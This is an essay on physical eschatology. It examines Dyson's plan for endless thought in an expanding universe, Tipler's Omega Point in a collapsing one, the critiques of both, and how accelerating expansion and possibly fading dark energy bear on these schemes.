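Dyson (2001) replied to Krauss and Starkman in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*. He conceded that they were right about digital life, which stores information in separate states, as a compact disc does. But he claimed that analog life, which uses continuous quantities, as an LP record does, could still survive. His example was the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's science-fiction novel, which is based on dust grains instead of molecules. The grains act on one another through electric and magnetic forces. Each grain might be frozen into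 its lowest energy state, but the grains would still move, and the cloud would use their motion to think.

Dyson gave only the result of his calculation, but the steps are short. Electric and gravitational energies fall as 1/L when a cloud of size L expands, so the temperature of the grains' motion falls as 1/L too, and their momentum as L^(−1/2). The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to (size × momentum)³, which gives

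(L × L^(−1/2))³ = L^(3/2)

A larger, colder cloud has more states. The gaps between neighbouring energy levels shrink as L^(−3/2), faster than the temperature falls, so the cloud never freezes.

Dyson has the better argument on this point, because Krauss and Starkman's proof applies to a system of fixed size and his cloud grows. But "analog" is a misleading name for the difference. Like a computer, the cloud has a finite number of states at any one time, and it escapes the proof because that number keeps increasing. A digital machine might escape in a similar way. The physicist Lee Smolin suggested that life could store information in topology, the way the parts of a system are linked, which cooling and expansion leave unchanged. A mailing-list message, *"analog computer" = useless hypothesis?*, quotes his suggestion.

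Freese and Kinney also defended Dyson in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), arguing that a growing horizon continually opens up new states of lower energy. They called the argument "obviously speculative". It is less convincing than the cloud, because a solid body's size determines its energy levels, and a more distant horizon doesn't make the body any bigger.

The cloud would still have to hold together. Dyson estimates that encounters between stars will eventually throw 90 to 99% of a galaxy's mass into space. Encounters between dust grains could scatter a cloud in the same way, unless it could steer the grains back. No one has shown that moving dust could do the work of a brain, either. In *Freeman Dyson on the Future of the Universe*, an interview for *Omni* (Davis, 1978), Dyson asked what would take the place of a muscle or a synapse and said he hadn't "the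 faintest idea."

### Whether the thoughts would repeat

Krauss and Starkman's argument about memory is simpler. A finite amount of matter can be arranged in only a finite number of ways. If thoughts are arrangements of matter, eternity "would become a prison," they wrote, because a civilization would eventually have all the thoughts it can have and from then on repeat them.

Krauss and Starkman added that a civilization with a full memory must erase something before it can learn anything new, and that erasing uses energy. But Dyson had already allowed for this. His Q counts the entropy that life produces in each moment, and his energy budget includes the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, for every bit of that entropy, about 10²³ bits a second for each person at the start. Erasure is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to avoid it with reversible computing,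 which Sandberg thought Dyson should have considered. Krauss and Starkman argued that such computers need a heat bath, meaning surroundings that can exchange small amounts of energy with them. In an expanding universe, a body receives only a finite number of photons over all future time, so it eventually loses contact with its surroundings.

A computer of fixed size must eventually repeat itself, although one with 10⁴² bits could take 2 to the power of 10⁴² steps before it had to. Dyson's cloud can avoid repetition because its number of possible states keeps growing. The Bekenstein bound allows this growth because it is proportional to size as well as energy. Noyes and Lindesay (2005), in *Scientific Eschatology*, similarly concluded that a fixed amount of energy spread through an ever larger volume has no upper limit on its entropy, so Dyson's analog memory might work in the universe he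 assumed.

That answers the objection in principle, but it might not satisfy someone who wanted to live forever. The society could always have new thoughts, but it could permanently remember almost none of them. On Dyson's schedule, it lives ten times as many moments each time the universe becomes ten thousand times older. A single star angle gains about 13 bits in that time, again assuming that precision improves in proportion to time.

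### The alarm clock

Hibernation also requires something to end each sleep. In *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman describe a clock made of two balls aimed at each other, which ring a bell when they collide. For a longer sleep, the balls have to move more slowly. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle doesn't allow anyone to fix both the position and the speed of a ball exactly, so over a time t the position of a ball of mass m becomes uncertain by at least about

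√(ħt/m)

For a one-kilogram ball, the quantum uncertainty in position reaches ten centimetres after 10³² seconds, and balls of about that width may then miss each other. If Dyson's society woke for one moment at a time, it would need to sleep for 10³² seconds at a stretch after about 10⁵³ years. Larger balls would postpone the problem, and a clock that grew with the universe might avoid it.

Size doesn't help against ordinary breakdown. Every clock has some chance of failing, and if it fails during a sleep, nobody is awake to repair it. Let p₁ be the chance that the society never wakes from its first sleep, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The chance that it always wakes is

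(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as no single failure is certain, this product is greater than zero only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite number. So however reliable the clocks are at first, they have to keep improving, even though the sleeps keep getting longer.

Spare clocks would help, and if each fails independently with the same chance, the number of spares has to grow only as the logarithm of the number of sleeps. But it still has to grow forever, and the society has a limited amount of matter. Krauss and Starkman win this argument as it stands. They noted that nobody had come up with a mechanism that could reliably wake a sleeper forever on finite energy. Dyson didn't discuss clocks in his 2001 reply. Krauss and Starkman also noted that chance fluctuations could destroy the sleepers as well as the clock, and a cloud of dust has no obvious protection against that.

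A fresh supply of energy would make hibernation less important. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik argued that if the universe expands even slightly unevenly, gravitational tides create temperature differences that could run a computer indefinitely.

The two sides never settled the dispute. Dyson said he was happy when he first read Krauss and Starkman's paper, because it was "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored." They exchanged arguments by email for two years and remained friends.

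### Dust, computers and many kinds of people

Dyson's paper does not argue that machines will replace biological life. Its argument requires minds that can leave flesh and blood behind, but it gives computers no special place among them, and minds made of dust suit the argument better. Biological life ends because the universe becomes too cold for it, long after the stars have died, not because it loses a competition.

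He also expected the change to happen by evolution. He reasoned that life had gone from slime to human beings in less than ten billion years, so another ten billion could easily change it just as much. In the *Omni* interview he said that turning from a human being into a black cloud "may seem a big order", but that one should expect changes of that size over billions of years anyway.

Dyson told Davis that humanity would probably not remain a single species for much longer, and he looked forward to "many different kinds of humanity" living in the asteroids. He found the large space colonies that the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill was planning "a little too hygienic". He preferred small groups of pioneers who paid about $40,000 each, roughly what he thought it had cost in real terms to settle America, and went far enough away that tax collectors couldn't find them.

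Dyson was wary of uploading. In 2001 he wrote that if the brain is partly analog, moving a mind into a digital computer might lose some of "our finer feelings and qualities", and he had no wish to try it himself. He said that between a silicon chip and a black cloud, he "would go for the black cloud every time."

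## Tipler's Omega Point and infinite computation in a collapsing universe

Dyson's plan for endless thought works only in a universe that expands forever. In a closed universe, he said, people could burrow into the Earth to escape the rising heat, but that would gain them only a few million years. He also worked out whether faster thinking could make up for the lack of time.

Let τ be the time left before the end. In the last stage of the collapse, the temperature of the radiation that fills space rises as τ^(−2/3), and life has to be at least as hot as its surroundings. Under Dyson's scaling hypothesis, thoughts come at a rate proportional to temperature. A creature that stays exactly as hot as the radiation therefore has a number of moments left proportional to

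∫ τ^(−2/3) dτ = 3τ^(1/3)

which is finite. Its power use is proportional to the square of its temperature, and over the same period that adds up to an infinite amount of energy. A hotter creature would think faster. If its temperature rose as 1/τ, it would have infinitely many moments, but it would need infinite energy too. Dyson concluded that nobody can fit an infinite subjective time into a finite universe.

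Tipler looked for a source of infinite energy. In an interview published as *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), he recalled that Dyson's paper had made him wonder whether life could last forever in a universe that ends.

### Energy from an uneven collapse

In Dyson's collapse, space shrinks at the same rate in every direction, so all the radiation heats up together and a machine has no temperature difference to run on. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler considered a collapse that is faster in one direction than in the others, a kind of uneven motion physicists call shear. He compared radiation to the gas in a refrigerator, which heats up when compressed. If the universe shrinks in only one direction, radiation travelling along that direction gets hotter and the rest does not. Life can run on the difference between the hot and cool parts of the sky, as plants now run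 on the difference between the Sun and cold space.

In the most extreme case, the length of the shrinking direction is proportional to τ, and so is the volume of the universe. The energy density of the shear grows as 1/τ². Multiplying density by volume gives the total energy:

E ∝ (1/τ²) × τ = 1/τ

The average temperature rises only as τ^(−1/3). Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, the number of bits that life can process is

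I = ∫ dE / (kT ln 2) ∝ τ^(−2/3)

which has no upper limit. Each time the remaining time falls to a thousandth of what it was, the energy grows a thousandfold, the temperature tenfold and the number of bits a hundredfold.

In Tipler's collapsing universe, the energy available to life can grow without violating the conservation of energy. Tipler cites Penrose's result that the total energy of a closed universe is zero, because negative gravitational energy cancels all other energy. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more negative, and the energy available to life can grow by the same amount.

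Under Dyson's rule, shear alone would still give only a finite number of moments, because the average temperature rises only as τ^(−1/3). Tipler dropped the rule and counted each bit processed as a thought, so that a machine can think as fast as its power supply allows. He argued that a person who thinks ten times as much as average has in effect lived ten times as long. But the number of bits can be the same whether one mind thinks for a long time or many minds think at once. For a mind that fills the universe to have an endless sequence of thoughts, its parts must keep exchanging signals until the end.

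### Steering the universe

Left to itself, a collapsing universe would shrink in one direction for a while, become rounder, and then start to shrink in another, long before the temperature differences were as large as Tipler needs. Life would have to keep it shrinking in one direction for longer, and Tipler thought it could do so only after occupying the whole universe. In his simulation, probes spread at 90% of the speed of light while the universe keeps expanding for about 10¹⁸ years. They have filled about 90% of it when it nears its greatest size, and they reach the rest after the collapse begins.

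Tipler expected small pushes to be enough because the collapse is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. His example was the Earth's position along its orbit, where any displacement doubles about every 3.5 million years. He wrote that if a butterfly flies one metre, the Earth will be on the other side of the Sun in 500 million years. This fits the doubling rate, since a one-gram butterfly shifts the Earth by about 10⁻²⁸ metres, which grows to the width of the orbit after 130 doublings, or 460 million years.

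Small changes can have large effects on a chaotic system, but it is hard to control what those effects will be. The philosopher John Leslie, who reviewed the book in the *London Review of Books* in 1995, pointed out that a butterfly would need immensely detailed knowledge of the world to choose where the Earth ended up, and that much of this information becomes scrambled, for instance when light scatters. In a letter about the review, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath objected that predicting a chaotic system takes infinitely precise measurements. This is an overstatement, because measurements of finite precision allow predictions for a limited time, and experimenters have steered chaotic systems by correcting them repeatedly. But life would have to keep making corrections, ever faster, until the end. Tipler also admitted that nobody knew whether the switch from one direction of collapse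 to another, which was part of the motion he wanted to control, is chaotic, though he predicted that it is.

Another difficulty is that distant colonies couldn't agree on a plan, because a signal sent from Earth today would reach the far side of the universe only around the time the collapse begins. Tipler replied that if matter is spread evenly enough, the same direction will be slightly hotter everywhere. Every colony will want to increase that difference to get more energy, so they will all push the same way without consulting one another. This assumes that every colony, after 10¹⁸ years of separate history, still puts energy first and does nothing to disrupt the others.

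### Signals that never stop crossing

Life must also steer the collapse so as to remove event horizons, which would divide it into isolated pieces if the universe collapsed evenly. In Tipler's uneven collapse, light can circle the universe any number of times along the shrinking direction, but horizons remain in the other two. The physicist Charles Misner had suggested that all the horizons could be removed if the universe shrank in one direction until light had gone around it, then in a second direction, then in a third, and then repeated the sequence. He proposed this for the beginning of the universe but gave it up when he realized how improbable such a sequence was. Tipler applied the idea to the end of the universe, where life could make the sequence happen.

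The universe has to shrink by a factor of about 70 for light to circle it once in one direction, so one trip in each of the three directions takes a factor of about 70³, or 343,000. A universe collapsing to zero size shrinks by this factor infinitely many times, so light completes infinitely many of these rounds in a finite time.

Almost all of these rounds would take place in conditions that no tested theory covers. By Dyson's equations, a universe that turns around after 10¹⁸ years has a maximum radius of about 6 × 10¹⁷ light years. Between that size and the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, there is time for only about a dozen rounds. Physicists expect present theories of space and time to fail below the Planck length. Tipler accepts that nearly all the computation happens there. He told Horgan that physicists solved the problem of quantum gravity in the 1960s and that their solution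 allows classical physics to be used all the way to the end. In a 2007 *New Scientist* review of a later book by Tipler, Dyson's critic Krauss objected that no such complete and consistent theory exists.

### Three conditions and a single point

Tipler gave an exact definition of life lasting forever. It uses the idea of a worldline, the path of an object through space and time, and has three conditions:

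1. Information processing continues along at least one worldline until the end of time.
2. The total amount of information processed from now on, in the region that can send signals to that worldline, is infinite.
3. The amount of information stored in that region grows without limit as the end approaches.

The third condition prevents the endless repetition that a fixed memory would bring. Tipler considered such repetition a horror, but Leslie argued that a pleasure repeated exactly is as good as it was the first time.

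The name "Omega Point" comes from the way Roger Penrose defined the boundary of space and time. Two worldlines that last until the end reach the same final point if exactly the same events can send signals to both. Horizons give different worldlines different final points, but in a universe without them, every worldline eventually receives signals from everywhere, so all of them reach one point. Tipler called it the Omega Point and expected it to bring back the dead. He identified it with God because by then life would be everywhere, control all matter and hold infinite information.

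The Omega Point is the edge of time rather than a moment within it, so nobody could live there. At every actual moment, the amount of stored information is finite. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy used this point to object to Tipler's theology, arguing that even if a quantity grows without limit as life approaches a boundary, it does not follow that something at the boundary possesses an infinite amount of it. The objection does not affect the claim about endless thought, which requires only that the growth never stop.

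### Machines without atoms

The most damaging criticism of the scheme as engineering came from the cosmologist George Ellis, who called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 review in *Nature*. Oppy quotes his main physical objection, which is that the temperature would rise without limit and break up molecules, then atoms, then atomic nuclei, leaving nothing that could reliably store complex information or process it in a controlled way.

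Tipler anticipated that ordinary memories would fail as the collapsing universe heated to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 degrees. Life would have to move its information out of matter before then. He suggested storing it in waves that travel around the universe, with the universe itself as the container, much as early computers stored data in pulses circulating in a tube. As space shrinks, the waves shrink with it, so the memory would adapt to higher temperatures on its own.

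This only partly answers Ellis. Waves can carry information, but a mind also has to read it, change it and correct errors, and Tipler described no device that could do this without atoms.

Loading the memory is difficult too. Light has to circle the universe several times while the temperature hardly changes, which a steady collapse doesn't allow. Tipler therefore needed something to halt the collapse for a while, and he thought the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, could do it. In his account, the field's energy is enormous, but a repulsive force from the cosmological constant cancels it. If shear weakened the Higgs field, the repulsion would win, and the universe would pulsate for a time instead of collapsing.

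### What the book predicted

Tipler presented the Omega Point as a theory that experiments could refute. His book lists six testable predictions, some of which contain several claims, and the table gives the main claims. Particle masses are in GeV, a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton. The Hubble constant measures how fast the universe is expanding now, in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

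| Prediction in 1994 | Result |
|---|---|
| The universe is closed, with a density just above the value at which space is flat | Space is too nearly flat for measurements to tell |
| All worldlines end at a single point | No known test |
| The number of possible particle states grows without limit as energy rises, but no faster than its cube | Untested at the energies that matter |
| Top quark mass of 185 ± 20 | About 173 |
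| Higgs boson mass of 220 ± 20 | About 125 |
| Hubble constant of 45 or less | About 67 to 73 |
| Early variations in density were about equally strong at all scales | Very nearly true |

Tipler's one clear numerical success was his prediction of the top quark's mass, which was not very risky. When he made it, experiments had already limited the mass to between about 91 and 200 GeV, and his range covered about a third of that. His prediction about density was no more distinctive, because cosmic inflation predicts the same pattern, as he acknowledged.

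The Higgs mass matters more because Tipler derived it from the scheme itself. The pulsations work best if the Higgs boson is as heavy as possible, so he chose the greatest mass that the standard theory of particles seemed to allow. The true mass is lower than his prediction by nearly five times his margin of error. Tipler told Horgan that most of his own predictions were wrong.

He has since proposed other tests. *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (Tipler, 2007) suggests that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang may be a field that is related to ordinary light but interacts with only some electrons. If so, it should pass through a thin graphite filter 39% more strongly than light would. Tipler told Horgan that the investor Peter Thiel had paid for an apparatus to look for such a field, and that it had shown the expected signal every time. A confirmed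 result would be important for physics, but it would concern the beginning of the universe and would not show that life survives to the end.

### From a principle to a proof

Tipler has argued for life's survival in three ways. One is the Final Anthropic Principle, which he and Barrow set out in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986): intelligent information processing must come into existence, and once it does, it will never die out. Martin Gardner, reviewing the book in *The New York Review of Books*, traced the idea to the physicist John Wheeler's suggestion that a universe is fully real only if it contains observers. If life died out, the universe would lose its observers and therefore its existence. Gardner thought this was metaphysics and fantasy, and proposed the name "CRAP, the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle".

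In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler made the claim a postulate and worked out what follows if life does survive. He was inconsistent about how confident he was. The preface calls his religious conclusions "straightforward deductions of the laws of physics", but Oppy found a later passage in which Tipler writes, "I do not even believe in the Omega Point", and says that only theoretical beauty supports it so far. Leslie took him to mean that he was not yet sure.

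Since then Tipler has claimed a proof. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001), gave an early version, and he published the full mathematics in *Reports on Progress in Physics* in 2005. It depends on unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of a system determines its past as well as its future, so that no information ever disappears. The argument runs as follows:

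1. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, the information about what had fallen into it would disappear, which unitarity forbids.
2. In a universe that lasts forever, black holes would have time to evaporate completely. The universe must therefore end first, in a collapse that includes everything.
3. If event horizons existed at the end, the Bekenstein bound would limit the universe's entropy to a constant times R², where R is its radius. As R fell to zero, entropy would have to fall to zero too.
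4. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot fall. There can therefore be no horizons, and the universe must end at a single point.
5. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless something steers it, and only intelligent life can do that. Life must therefore survive to the end.
6. Steering takes infinitely many adjustments, each of which creates at least one bit of entropy, so life will process an infinite amount of information.

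"If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?" Tipler wrote.

#### Black holes and lost information

Many physicists reject the argument's starting premise. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that he and many others did not accept Hawking's proof that evaporation destroys information. Hawking later changed his mind, which Tipler acknowledges but considers irrelevant. Hawking's original calculation treated gravity classically, an approximation that should break down in the last moments of a black hole. Someone who trusts unitarity can therefore conclude that the information escapes in some way the calculation missed, without concluding that the universe must end.

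Tipler replied that his explanation of how information escapes is the only one that requires no new laws of physics. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (2000), he and four colleagues argued that a universe ending at a single point solves the problem, because nothing that falls into a black hole stays hidden forever. Even if that is right, a collapsing universe is one possible solution among several. To prove his case, Tipler would have to rule out the others, and the lack of a complete theory of quantum gravity is a reason to expect some new physics here.

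#### The Bekenstein bound at the end of time

Bekenstein's original bound may not apply to a universe in its final collapse, which is neither isolated in the ordinary sense nor weakly gravitating. Bekenstein later accepted a reformulation by the physicist Raphael Bousso that does not force entropy to zero near the end of such a collapse. Under Bousso's version, horizons no longer conflict with the second law, so Tipler's reason for excluding them disappears. Tipler maintains that Bekenstein's original position was correct.

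Even Bekenstein's original bound is a problem for Tipler. Bekenstein had applied it to the beginning of the universe and inferred from the vanishing entropy that the universe never had zero size. The same reasoning about the end would suggest that the collapse stops before zero size. Ellis and David Coule argued that in any closed universe the bound forces information towards zero as the radius shrinks, whether or not there are horizons, which would make infinite computation impossible. Tipler answered in *Genesis* that their version would violate the second law throughout the universe at an energy of only 50,000 GeV. That is far below the level at which physicists expect known laws to fail, so he concluded that their version is wrong when there are no horizons. His answer gives a reason to doubt their use of the bound, but it doesn't show that his own use is correct.

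#### Whether physics can require life

The step from an improbable collapse to the presence of life is the weakest in the argument. Oppy points out that an outcome can have a probability of zero and still be possible, just as a dart has to land somewhere although its chance of hitting any exact point is zero. And if the laws of physics did rule out horizons, a collapse without them would be the only possible kind, so it would not be improbable.

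Tipler defends the step by reviving the idea that the universe has goals. He argues that unitarity means the final state determines the present as fully as the present determines the future, so life's survival at the end can explain what happens now. But this is true of every possible final state, including one in which all life is dead, so unitarity gives no reason to prefer a future with life in it.

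The conclusion would also be a strange physical law, because it would mean that all the civilizations in the universe together could not make a fatal mistake or decide against steering the collapse. Tipler's proof requires failure to be impossible, but his engineering scheme requires only that success be possible and does not support the stronger claim.

### Sympathetic readers

Leslie thought Tipler was too sure of his conclusions and that there were many reasons to doubt them. But he called Tipler's book a major contribution to the field Dyson had opened, because its speculation was based on actual calculations.

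The most important endorsement came from David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Deutsch held that the laws of physics permit a universal computer, one that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a machine would need unlimited memory and computing steps, which a universe ending at an Omega Point could supply. He thought the theory should be accepted until it was refuted, but he separated the physics from Tipler's theology and did not accept that the final intelligence would be God in the traditional sense. His support depends on his principle that physics permits such a machine. Computers can be universal in the usual sense, able to run any program given enough memory, even in a universe that never provides enough memory for every program.

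Theologians and scientists debated the book in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. The astronomer Donald York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, called it wonderful and well written, and said it challenged physics, theology and apparently common sense. Birtel, in the same journal, described reactions "ranging from outrage to incredulity". The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was enthusiastic, but Oppy attributed this to confusion. In traditional theology God is a person who creates and sustains the world, and Oppy argued that a point on the boundary of space and time cannot be a person. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, found some interesting parallels but thought Tipler often relied on similarities between words. Ellis complained that the book would make things harder for others studying science and theology.

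### An acceleration in the wrong place

Tipler's main regret is failing to predict that the expansion of the universe is already accelerating, which astronomers discovered in 1998. He told Horgan that he could and should have predicted it, and called his error "The worst mistake of my life!" In 1994 he expected the cosmological constant to cause acceleration only during the collapse, when life would need a pause to move its information out of matter. To get this result, he had assumed an unusual link between the Higgs field and gravity, which he now calls nonsense. He blames this mistake for most of the book's failed predictions.

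Moving the acceleration to the present creates a larger problem than it solves. A repulsive force would delay the end and give life more time during a collapse, but during the expansion it can prevent the collapse altogether, leaving no shear energy and no Omega Point. Barrow and Tipler showed in 1986 that life dies out if acceleration continues forever, and Tipler accepts that his theory would then be false. He expects future civilizations to stop the acceleration by converting matter entirely into energy, which they would do anyway for fuel.

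## What the accelerating expansion of the universe does to these schemes

Dyson and Tipler made their calculations when astronomers expected gravity to be slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 two teams measured the expansion using type Ia supernovae, exploding white dwarf stars that all reach nearly the same brightness. An explosion's apparent brightness indicates its distance, and the stretching of its light shows how much space has grown since. The distant supernovae were fainter, and so farther away, than a slowing universe allows, which meant the expansion was speeding up. The team leaders won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

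Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 68% of the matter and energy in the universe. In the standard theory it is a cosmological constant, so every cubic metre of space always contains the same small amount. Matter thins out as space grows and dark energy does not, so dark energy eventually controls the expansion. Distances between far-apart galaxies then grow exponentially:

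a(t) ∝ e^(Ht)

Here a is the scale of the universe and H is the expansion rate, which settles at one part in 17.3 billion per year. At that rate, distances double every 12 billion years.

### How many galaxies are still within reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe remains within reach as its expansion accelerates. A light signal that leaves Earth today can eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Since no craft can outrun light, this distance also limits the reachable universe, the galaxies that a craft leaving now could reach.

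Slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies. A craft that keeps up a fixed fraction of light speed has that fraction of light's range, and the number of galaxies it can reach falls with the cube of the fraction. At 10% of light speed, it can reach 20 million. A craft that coasts reaches even fewer, because expansion gradually reduces its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord puts the loss of range at up to half. This partly explains why Armstrong and Sandberg, whose probes coast, counted only 4.1 billion galaxies at 99% of light speed.

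The limit also moves inward by one light year a year, measured on today's scale. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe that each year of delay costs is

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in about 5.5 billion. That comes to roughly three galaxies a year. For longer delays, the losses that Ord calculates leave these shares:

| Delay before departure | Share of today's reachable galaxies that remains |
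|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the Local Group |

Better engineering could easily make up for the galaxies lost through delay, however much they matter morally. If a year's work made the craft faster by one part in 16.5 billion, it would bring as many galaxies within reach as the year's delay had put out of reach.

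In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies held together by gravity will be isolated from the others. Krauss and Starkman expected our group to be the local supercluster, but the later simulations that Ord uses leave only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group. The wavelength of light from everything else grows about 5,000-fold every 150 billion years. In a little over two trillion years, even gamma rays from outside the group would have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so nobody could detect them.

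Moravec's bubble of Mind could spread through billions of galaxies, but it could not remain one mind. A craft can return only from within half the maximum one-way distance, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. Later, the bubble would break up into separate parts that could never exchange another signal.

### A floor under the temperature of space

An accelerating universe has an event horizon around every observer, and quantum theory gives that horizon a temperature, much as it does the edge of a black hole:

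T = ħH / 2πk

If dark energy is constant, the expansion rate H eventually stops changing, and so does the temperature T, which settles between 2 and 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Space cools towards this temperature but never below it.

This lower limit on temperature means that Dyson's hibernating society could not go on thinking forever. It gets infinitely many moments of thought from a finite store of energy only because each moment uses less energy than the one before. The energy per moment is kQθ, where Q is the society's complexity and θ its temperature. Once θ can fall no further, every moment uses the same amount of energy, so a finite store lasts for only a finite number of moments. On Dyson's schedule, the society would reach the minimum temperature after about 10⁹⁵ years and 3 × 10³⁹ moments. Its remaining energy would then be enough for at most twice that many more moments.

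Refrigeration doesn't help, because cooling the society below the temperature of its surroundings uses more energy than it saves. The horizon's radiation is no use as fuel either. Krauss and Starkman point out that it would warm a cold body, but that cooling the body beforehand would take more energy than anyone could get back.

Dyson's other defence, the dust cloud that escapes freezing by growing forever, also fails. In the far future, anything that drifts more than 17.3 billion light years away can never return, which limits the cloud's size. A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of states, so the cloud's thoughts must eventually repeat. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a 2004 text by Dyson himself for the conclusion that his scheme does not work if the acceleration continues.

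Endless expansion also rules out the collapse that Tipler's scheme depends on. Ćirković and Bostrom argued in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* (2000) that the supernova results had refuted, at least within a single universe, the claim that intelligence never dies out once it exists.

Tipler answers that life will control the acceleration. He told Horgan that this control lets life from a single source engulf the whole universe. But nothing that starts on Earth can affect anything beyond 16.5 billion light years. Even if people could switch off dark energy, and the change spread outward at the speed of light, the expansion ahead of it would still be accelerating, so the change would get no farther than an ordinary light signal. Civilizations beyond that distance would have to switch off dark energy independently.

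### Ways around the floor

The floor exists because constant dark energy holds H fixed. Freese and Kinney asked what happens if dark energy thins out slightly as space expands. Cosmologists describe this with a number w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1, and any value below −1/3 makes the expansion accelerate. When dark energy dominates, the expansion rate changes as

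dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H²

If dark energy has w = −1, the Hubble rate H stays constant. If w has any constant value between −1 and −1/3, H falls as 1/t, and the horizon temperature falls with it. Dyson's society cools more slowly, as t^(−3/8), so space stays colder than the society and his schedule works again.

Even w = −0.999 would be enough to leave open the possibility of endless thought. No measurement is perfectly precise, so astronomers could never exclude a value this close to −1, and supernova observations alone cannot prove that thought must end. Memory would still be limited, because more matter keeps passing out of reach as long as the expansion accelerates, and a finite system can hold only a finite number of memories. Freese and Kinney concluded that "while life itself may be immortal, any individual is doomed to mortality." Hibernating minds would also need an alarm clock that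 never fails, which a colder universe does not provide.

The proposal to draw power from uneven expansion relies, like Tipler's shear, on light reaching different temperatures in different directions. In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik found that an engine powered by these differences could process unlimited information even if its efficiency fell gradually towards zero. But constant dark energy smooths out the unevenness exponentially fast, and they expected any lasting acceleration to have a similar effect. Their engine therefore works only if the acceleration ends, which requires more than a slow thinning of dark energy.

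Ćirković and Bostrom considered whether a civilization could leave the universe altogether. In some theories of the early universe, new regions keep forming and ours is one of a great many. A civilization might move to a younger region through a wormhole, a tunnel through space and time, but it would have to develop the technology before its own region became uninhabitable. They saw a difficulty with this idea. If such journeys are possible, travellers from much older regions should have arrived here already. Nobody knows whether a usable wormhole can exist.

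### Sleeping until the universe is colder

A civilization that accepts a finite future still has to decide when to use its energy. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is lower in a colder universe. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that an advanced civilization would gather resources and then aestivate until the universe cooled, as some animals lie dormant through a hot summer. They suggested that alien civilizations might be doing so now.

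The claimed gain from waiting is a factor of about 10³⁰. Space is at 2.7 K today, about 10³⁰ times the floor, so a joule would eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Space has to double in size about a hundred times to cool that far, which at 12 billion years per doubling takes more than a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion. Minds that run on computers could pause themselves and notice no delay. The floor also gives them a reason to stop waiting. If space went on cooling exponentially forever, waiting longer would always be better, and they would never use their energy.

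Even reversible computers would need this energy, because correcting errors means erasing bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main cause of errors, so further cooling no longer makes memories more reliable. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, which might be a sensible time to wake.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no reason to sleep now. The dispute is about what erasing a bit uses up. Landauer's formula gives the answer as an amount of energy because it assumes that the computer must dump its entropy into surroundings at a fixed temperature, such as the background radiation. But a computer can put entropy into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Erasing one bit then uses up one bit of the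 remaining order, whatever the temperature of space.

Two litres of water are enough to show this. Let one be at 350 K and the other at 300 K. An engine running on the difference can erase bits and put their entropy into the cooler water, until both litres are at 325 K. If C is the heat capacity of one litre, their combined entropy has risen by

ΔS = C ln(325² / (350 × 300))

which is room for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ erased bits. The temperature of space appears nowhere in the formula, so waiting a trillion years would not increase this number. If the owner instead lets the two litres mix, the same entropy appears and nobody has erased anything.

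Erasing these bits early also loses nothing later, because the water keeps all its heat, and a civilization that insulates it can use that heat against the cold of the distant future. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting helps, but only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and that matter has come to internal equilibrium. Today the stars give off heat that nobody uses, which is a reason to act early.

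Their argument refutes the case for sleeping through the present, but it leaves open the possibility of a very large gain at the end. It is doubtful that anyone could achieve this gain, because the water would need almost perfect insulation for over a trillion years, and Ord cautions that reliable computers may be impossible anywhere near 10⁻³⁰ K.

### Whether dark energy is fading

All these results depend on how dark energy behaves in the future, and recent observations have cast doubt on whether it is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping the positions and distances of almost 50 million galaxies, which lets astronomers reconstruct how fast the universe expanded at different times. The DESI team's analysis of its first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggested that the expansion is still accelerating but that dark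 energy is getting weaker.

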